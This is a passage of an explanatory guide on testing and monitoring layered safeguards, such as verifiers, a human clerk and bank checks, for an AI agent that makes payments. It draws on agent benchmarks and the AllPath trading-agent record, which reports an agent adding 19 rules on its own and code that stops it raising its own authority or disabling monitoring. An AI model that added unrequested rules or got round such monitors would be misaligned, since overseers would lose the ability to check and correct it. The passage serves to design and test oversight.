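A human reviewer contributes most when she has evidence the system lacks. The clerk may have ordered the paper herself, or remember that Northfield Packaging delivers only boxes. A reviewer without such knowledge who only compares the invoice with the supplier file checks much the same evidence as the verifier, and will be slower. For doubtful payments, a company should choose the reviewer who knows the purchase, even if someone else is free sooner.

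### Why partly dependent layers still help

Any layer in the payment stack can stop a payment by itself, so adding a second verifier can't let through a payment that the other layers would have stopped, as long as the clerk and the other layers remain as careful as before. It does add false alarms. Kohli's panel did no better than its best judge, but his judges voted, so several weak ones could outvote a strong one. His result therefore doesn't show that a second verifier would be a waste of money in the payment stack.

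Voting can help even when errors are correlated. When Ron and colleagues combined their 48 programs into every group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Most of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, without which the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting did less to remove the widely shared faults, and the worst group still failed 419 times.

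In the worked example, a second verifier from a different family would reduce the mix-ups that reach the later layers from 40 to 27. If those layers caught the same share as before, about 10 wrong payments a month would go through instead of 15, saving roughly €27,000 at an average unrecovered loss of €5,520 each. If the second verifier also stopped 1% of the correct payments, reviewing them at €12 each would cost about €1,200, on top of the cost of running the model. The later layers would probably catch a smaller share of the remaining mix-ups, so €27,000 is an upper estimate, but the second verifier would still be worth having.

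Sending the bank the name on the invoice would save more. At the 10% miss rate assumed earlier, it would cut the 15 wrong payments to one or two and save about €75,000 a month. If trading names caused 600 false alarms, which is the number of correct payments the clerk now confirms one by one, the reviews would cost €7,200. The bank check would also catch the false trading name, which a second verifier reading the same supplier file would probably accept.

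## Testing the whole system and monitoring it in use

The miss rates in the worked example are invented, so a company has to measure its own, including how often several layers miss the same error.

### A test plan

The company needs a copy of its system in which the payment tool records payments without sending them. The test then runs in this order:

1. Collect the agent's own errors. The agent drafts payments for old invoices, using the supplier file as it stood at the time. Code compares each draft with what the company ended up paying after any corrections. At an error rate of 2%, 10,000 old invoices yield about 200 wrong drafts.
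2. Run every layer on every draft, including drafts that another layer has already blocked.
3. Run the verifier at least twice on each wrong draft.
4. Remove one layer at a time and repeat the test.
5. Report misses and false blocks together, for each layer and each kind of error.

Staff could invent errors more quickly than they could collect the agent's real ones, but Han warns that a verifier may catch invented errors more easily than those its own agent makes. Invented errors are still useful for testing faults too rare to turn up in 10,000 invoices, such as the false trading name, but the company should report those results separately.

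The second step is necessary because, in normal use, a payment that one layer has blocked never reaches the next. When the provenance check rejects an invented account number, nobody finds out whether the verifier and the clerk would both have missed it, which would matter if the check ever broke down. Running every layer also settles a question that the earlier three-layer calculation left open. If the verifier misses 40 of the 80 supplier mix-ups and the clerk misses 64, anywhere from 24 to 40 could get past both. A test might produce these counts (also invented):

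| | Clerk stops it | Clerk misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier stops it | 12 | 28 |
| Verifier misses it | 4 | 36 |

Both miss the same 36 mix-ups, compared with 32 if their misses were independent. To get the clerk's figures, the company has to put the wrong payments into her usual queue about as often as errors normally appear there, and have code cancel any she approves. If she saw errors much more often than usual, she would probably be more alert than she normally is.

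The same table gives a first estimate of what each layer contributes. Without the verifier, 64 mix-ups would get past the clerk, and without the clerk, 40 would get past the verifier. The company still has to run the system with each layer switched off in turn, because layers affect one another. For example, a rejection makes the agent redraft, and a green tick may make the clerk less careful.

Removing a layer can improve the results. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested several sets of safeguards on simulated banking tasks. The agent completed more of the main tasks with simple structural checks alone than with either of two combinations built around model-based gates and recovery steps, though input-length limits and the way the agent recovered from a block strongly affected the results. The Verifier Tax study likewise found that intercepting most violations barely raised the rate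 of safe success.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the test runs begin and reporting each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. Test results should also include coverage, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines as the share of required checks that ran before their deadline. If a verifier must check 10,000 drafts and times out on 300, its coverage is 97%. Coverage measures only whether checks ran on time, so a verifier that catches no errors can still have 100% coverage.

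The log should include every tool call as well as the final decision. When Khatchadourian had financial agents repeat the same task, their decisions agreed 94% to 95% of the time, but their tool calls, including inputs and results, agreed only 45% to 52% of the time. In another test, he deleted the same calls from each repeated record and agreement remained perfect, so consistent decisions don't prove that the agent looked anything up.

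### Estimating correlation from repeated verdicts

Two verdicts on each error are enough to estimate how strongly a verifier's misses overlap from one run to the next. If m₁ is the average miss rate and m₂ is the share of errors that the verifier misses both times, Han's estimate of the correlation ρ is

ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) ÷ [m₁ × (1 − m₁)]

Suppose the example's verifier judges each of the 200 wrong drafts twice, accepting 20 both times, 52 once and 128 neither time. It accepts a wrong draft in 92 of 400 verdicts, so m₁ is 23%. It accepts 20 of the 200 drafts both times, so m₂ is 10%. The correlation between the two verdicts is (0.10 − 0.0529) ÷ 0.1771, or about 0.27. With the beta distribution that Han uses, three runs of this verifier would all accept about 11 of the 200 wrong drafts, compared with 2.4 under the product rule, which treats the runs as independent.

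The two verdicts must come from separate runs with the temperature above zero, since a stored answer would repeat the first verdict. With only 200 errors, the estimated correlation could be off by about 0.15 in either direction. In Han's simulation, which used 4,000 cases and a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts per case gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave almost exactly the true value.

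Estimating how many errors the verifier can never catch takes far more verdicts. Han compared a simulated verifier that always accepted a tenth of the errors with one that accepted that tenth 97% of the time. Five verdicts per error were barely enough to tell the two apart, but fifty were enough. The difference matters because only the second verifier would eventually catch those errors if the company kept adding runs.

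Extra runs of the same verifier are worth paying for if the correlation is close to zero, but if it is high, the money is better spent on a check that uses different evidence. For two different layers, such as the verifier and the clerk, the company should directly count the errors that both miss, as in the table above.

### τ-bench and repeated success

Public benchmarks can help a company choose a model before it has collected errors from its own agent. The best known for this kind of agent is τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test used in the Verifier Tax study. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, launched it in June 2024. The agent must follow a written policy and use tools to change a database. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that an attempt succeeds if the final database exactly matches the expected one and the agent's messages contain the required information.

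A later version of the test, τ²-bench (June 2025), lets the simulated customer use tools too. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (March 2026) adds a banking domain and voice conversations, and corrects older tasks. The corrections were overdue, since Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists faults in the grading or description of 24 of the original 50 airline tasks.

The measure pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds c times in n attempts, the estimate is

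pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. A more lenient measure, pass@k, requires only one success in k attempts. An agent that succeeds three times in four has a pass^2 of 3 ÷ 6, or 50%, and a pass@2 of 100%. The formula assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones, so the test has to restore the database each time.

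The pass^k estimate is unreliable for a single task when k is close to n, the number of trials. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. The formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%, which the paper treats as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, that chance would be 16.8%.

The banking domain is the closest to payments. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes its 97 tasks, in which an agent has to search 698 documents for the bank's rules and often for the tools it needs. At launch in March 2026, the best system passed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt, and no system passed more than 13.4% on all four attempts. Giving the agent the right documents raised the best single-attempt score only to 39.7%, so most of the difficulty lay in applying the rules. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*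 later reported that GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% on one attempt and 20.6% on all four. Qwen3.8 Max now has the highest single-attempt score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3%.

If all the tasks had been equally hard for GPT-5.5, a 37.4% success rate would have given a pass^4 (the share of tasks passed on all four attempts) of only 2%. The actual 20.6% means that the model reliably passes some tasks and fails others. A company can use this pattern by giving the agent only the kinds of task it passes every time.

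The ranking of models depends on the measure used. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi K3 passed 93.9% of them at least once but only 17.6% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score for passing all 20 times, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came second at 46.9%, although it ranked fifth on single attempts.

One task in *Bank-World* (2026) is to settle the sale of a truck. The agent first hears of a $48,000 wire, but the signed bill of sale includes a $1,450 credit for tires, so the correct amount is $46,550. Across 25 banking conversations with eight attempts each, Grok passed 22 at least once but none on every attempt. Sol passed 14 at least once, including five that it passed on every attempt.

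None of these success rates distinguishes doing nothing from doing the wrong thing. In payments, the first error causes a delay and the second loses money, so a company has to count them separately in its own test. Checking the final database can also miss a violation earlier in the task, such as the search for the invented customer "John Doe" that τ-bench scored as a success.

### What a simulated user leaves untested

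Simulated customers make a test repeatable. In one example from Shi and colleagues, the agent freezes all three of a simulated customer's cards, and only then does the customer reveal that the lost debit card was in a jacket pocket. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared human and simulated users on 165 τ-bench tasks and found that they differed in how they communicated, gave information and answered questions. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people.

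*τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a newer test in which agents build other agents, acknowledges that its simulated clients differ from real clients, who disagree with one another, change their requirements during the work, and may have undocumented or contradictory rules.

For payments, the benchmark's main gap is user confirmation. Its simulated customer has the correct request in its instructions and doesn't become less attentive, as a person might after approving hundreds of payments in a day. The benchmark can therefore test whether an agent asks for approval, but not whether a person would notice that a payment was going to the wrong Northfield.

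A company can find out how far to trust a simulation by comparing it with the company's own records. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank compared simulated conversations with real ones, then measured how changes based on the simulations affected real business results.

### How many clean cases a claim needs

Once the system is in use, the company can audit a random sample of the payments it has made. As with the confidence scores, a clean sample of n payments supports an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate, because at a true rate of p the chance of a clean sample, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. The table applies this to the example's 9,445 executed payments a month, at €12 per audit:

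| Payments audited, all correct | Upper limit on error rate | Wrong payments a month at that limit | Cost of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 94 | €3,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 28 | €12,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | €36,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 | €120,000 |

Supporting a claimed error rate of 0.03% therefore takes about 10,000 cases without an error, which is more than a month's payments. The system would have a three-in-four chance of getting through that many without an error only if its true error rate were about 0.003%.

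Testing the layers only on wrong drafts doesn't reduce the number of invoices needed, but it avoids auditing by hand, because code can check the agent's drafts for old invoices against known answers. At the agent's 2% error rate, it takes 10,000 invoices to find 200 wrong drafts. If the layers stop all 200, the upper limit on their joint miss rate is 1.5%, and 1.5% of 2% is again 0.03%.

The limit also holds only if errors are independent. A false trading name can affect every invoice from one supplier, so 10,000 payments to 300 suppliers provide much less evidence about that kind of fault than 10,000 independent payments would.

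### The AllPath trading agent

Few published records describe what each layer did in a working system. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) gives a record from 11 August to 2 October 2026 for a personal agent that trades shares and options. The agent traded at live market prices in a paper account, which holds no real money. A second account mirrored the operator's real investments but never sent orders.

Each of the agent's strategies is a file that contains a reason for holding an investment, a set of trading rules, a level of authority and a status. Ordinary code compares the rules with market prices every 15 to 60 minutes. When a rule is triggered, the code either trades within fixed limits or asks the operator, depending on the strategy's level of authority. Every night, a Claude model reviews the day's trading and may propose changes to the strategies. Code applies a change only if the file hasn't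 changed since the model read it, the version number goes up, and the authority and status stay the same, so the agent can't use a revision to give itself more authority or turn off monitoring.

For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve each change proposed in the nightly review. The operator approved four of the six proposals, and the median wait for a decision was 8.8 hours. One of the approved changes fixed a serious fault. The rules capped a position at "12", meaning 12%, but the system measured positions as decimals (0.2 for 20%), so the cap had no effect.

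The operator vetoed the other two proposals, although both had passed every code check. Share prices had risen, and the agent proposed buying near the new level. The operator believed that chip stocks were cyclical and preferred to wait for them to fall, a disagreement that code could not have settled.

For the next five weeks, changes from the nightly review took effect automatically, each within about two minutes. The system applied 56, and the code gates rejected none. The 57 changes that the agent proposed in chat still needed approval. The operator approved 53 and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced the other three.

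The operator later used the chat to remove 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added on its own, after a median of eight days. In one case, the agent had added the same kind of exit rule to four strategies in a single night. Zhang points out that removing a rule doesn't prove it was wrong, and interprets the removals as human oversight happening later than before. Late review may be good enough for a trading rule that hasn't been triggered, but a payment can't be deleted eight days after it was sent.

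The lack of rejections is weak evidence about the gates, because code had already run many of the same checks when the agent submitted each proposal. Zhang concludes that each layer caught a different kind of failure. That may be true, but nobody reviewed the 56 automatic changes before they took effect, so we can't tell from the record how much the operator's judgement would have overlapped with the code's checks.

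Zhang's full list of twenty faults and incidents gives a better idea of what each safeguard found:

| How it came to light | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | 13 | An old proposal could undo a newer stop-loss; one order could run twice; a retry doubled the nightly review's budget |
| Operator, in use | 3 | Strategies that nothing was monitoring; records of trades that never happened; a password with a hidden character |
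| Code, in use | 3 | A software outage; an invalid price; an unreadable analysis, which the system sent to a person |
| Design decision | 1 | The ban on changing the agent's own authority |

One entry is doubtful. The system displayed the time of an order as the time of the trade, which misled the operator by 17 hours. According to the full list, the review before release found this error, but according to a shorter table in the paper, the operator did.

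The unmonitored strategies are the most useful example for other systems. All four live strategies had the status "draft" for days. The monitoring code skipped drafts, so no stop-loss could have worked, yet every screen looked normal. The gates couldn't have caught the problem because they had no proposal to check. The operator found it by hand, and unmonitored strategies now have a permanent "not monitored" label on every screen. A payment system would have a similar fault if its verifier stopped running and the clerk's screen didn't change.

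The broker's reply reported success but contained no order number, so the system recorded five orders as submitted although the trades never happened. It also used up the five one-time rules behind those orders. The operator noticed while reading the journal. To avoid the same problem, a payment tool should treat a reply without a payment reference as an error.

All this comes from one operator, who is also the paper's first author and explained the vetoes from memory. With real money at stake, that operator might have been more careful or overruled the agent more often. The market also changed between the two periods, so Zhang doesn't claim that either arrangement was safer.

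### Signals to watch in use

A supplier's statement may reveal a wrong payment only weeks later, so a company needs earlier signs that a layer is weakening.

A falling rejection rate is one such sign. The clerk in the example stops about 45 of the 630 payments she sees each month, or 11 a week. If her usual rate hadn't changed, she would stop three or fewer in a week less than once in 200 weeks. Such a week may mean that the agent has improved or that she has stopped checking. The company can find out which by adding a few of the agent's past errors to her queue, again with code that cancels any she approves. It can test the verifier the same way every day for little more than the cost of the calls.

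Faster approvals are also ambiguous, since a clerk gets quicker as she learns the suppliers. A sudden drop in approval time is more worrying than a gradual one, especially on payments where the two names differ. If her median time on those falls from 33 seconds to 5, she probably isn't reading the invoice.

Any update to a model, prompt or tool can change the miss rates. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording the versions and settings behind each result, including the verifier, the recovery rules and the point at which a person takes over. Before a planned update, the company should run its stored errors and a sample of correct payments through the old and new versions. It should retest the verifier even if it updates only the agent.

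Staff can learn from near misses, which are wrong payments stopped only by the last layer before execution, without losing money. The clerk in the example stops 15 a month, each of which has passed four earlier layers. Staff should record why each of those layers let the payment through, then search for completed payments with the same fault. If near misses rise to 30 a month while the number of payments and the clerk's catch rate stay the same, an earlier layer has probably weakened or the agent is making more mistakes.

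### When to reduce the agent's authority

AllPath has a switch that ends automatic changes if losses pass a set limit, and only a person can reset it. The switch never tripped during the trial, so its value in practice is unknown. For payments, losses come to light too late to be the only trigger. A company could use rules like these:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The verifier or the bank reconciliation stops running | Hold new payments until it works again |
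| The bank statement shows a payment that nobody approved | Let the agent draft payments but not send them |
| A test error of a kind the layers used to stop gets past all of them | Require individual confirmation for payments of that kind |
| Near misses double within a month | Lower the value cap and suspend batch approval |
| A provider changes the model without notice | Let the agent draft only, until it passes the stored tests |

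The company should choose these limits in advance, when nobody is under pressure to keep payments moving. Code should reduce the agent's authority automatically, but only a person should restore it, after finding the cause and repeating the relevant test.

An agent whose authority has been reduced should still be able to take actions that lower risk. AllPath's value limits never block closing an options position, because Zhang regards a gate that traps the operator in an investment as a hazard in itself. A payment agent that may no longer send money should still be able to cancel a queued payment.
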